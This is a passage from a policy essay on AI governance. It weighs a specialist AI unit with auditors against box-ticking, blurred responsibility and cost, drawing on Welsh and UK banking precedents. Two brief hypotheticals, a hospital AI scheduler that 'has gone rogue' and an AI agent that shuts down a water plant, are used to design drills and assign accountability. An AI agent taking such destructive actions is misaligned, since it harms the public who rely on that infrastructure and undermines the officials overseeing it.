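Critics of twin-track designs can point to Wales, where Mick Antoniw, a former minister who sat on the committee that reviewed the Act, warned that it could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", according to the Caerphilly Observer. Box-ticking also happened in banks, and self-rated scorecards like UN-SWAP invite it. The danger grows with the number of forms, so the 40-post country asks most departments for one short statement a year and spends its effort on about 60 real decisions. Its auditors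 could also run surprise exercises that can't be passed with paperwork alone, such as telling a hospital that its AI scheduling system has gone rogue and watching what staff do. Some box-ticking will remain, because a department that doesn't care about a risk can always do the minimum.

A more serious objection is that adding a unit and an auditor blurs responsibility, because each official then has two others to blame. The banking commission warned that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned", a line quoted in the Bank of England's *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*. UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* explains that the commission wanted banks to assign their most important responsibilities to specific senior people. It did not want to abolish the checkers. The Chartered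 Institute of Internal Auditors, which admittedly represents one group of checkers, welcomed the central role the commission gave to internal audit.

The same remedy works in government if each person answers for a different thing. Suppose an AI agent in the example country shuts down a water plant. The chief official of the energy and water department answers for buying the agent, the head of the unit for the quality of the unit's opinion, and the auditors for whether they checked the department. If the minister rejected a warning, the published reasons will show it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a favourable opinion turns out to be wrong, because the department will say that the experts approved the purchase. The unit can limit this defence by listing in each opinion what it did not test, and the law can state that an opinion never transfers the decision to the unit.

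A general duty takes up officials' time even without specialists, so a government that counts only specialists' salaries will underestimate its cost. The Welsh partnerships that spent nearly half of each cycle on preparation had no large unit to pay for. In the example, if departments spend five days preparing each request for an opinion, 62 requests take 310 days of staff time, or about one and a half posts. The delay could matter more than the salaries, because a useful hospital system might arrive three weeks late. This is a reason to exempt small changes to systems the unit has already examined.

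A country that can't afford 40 posts could cut the ten testers first and use the published findings of larger institutes. It would then depend on those institutes to keep publishing, and the US centre has already stopped.
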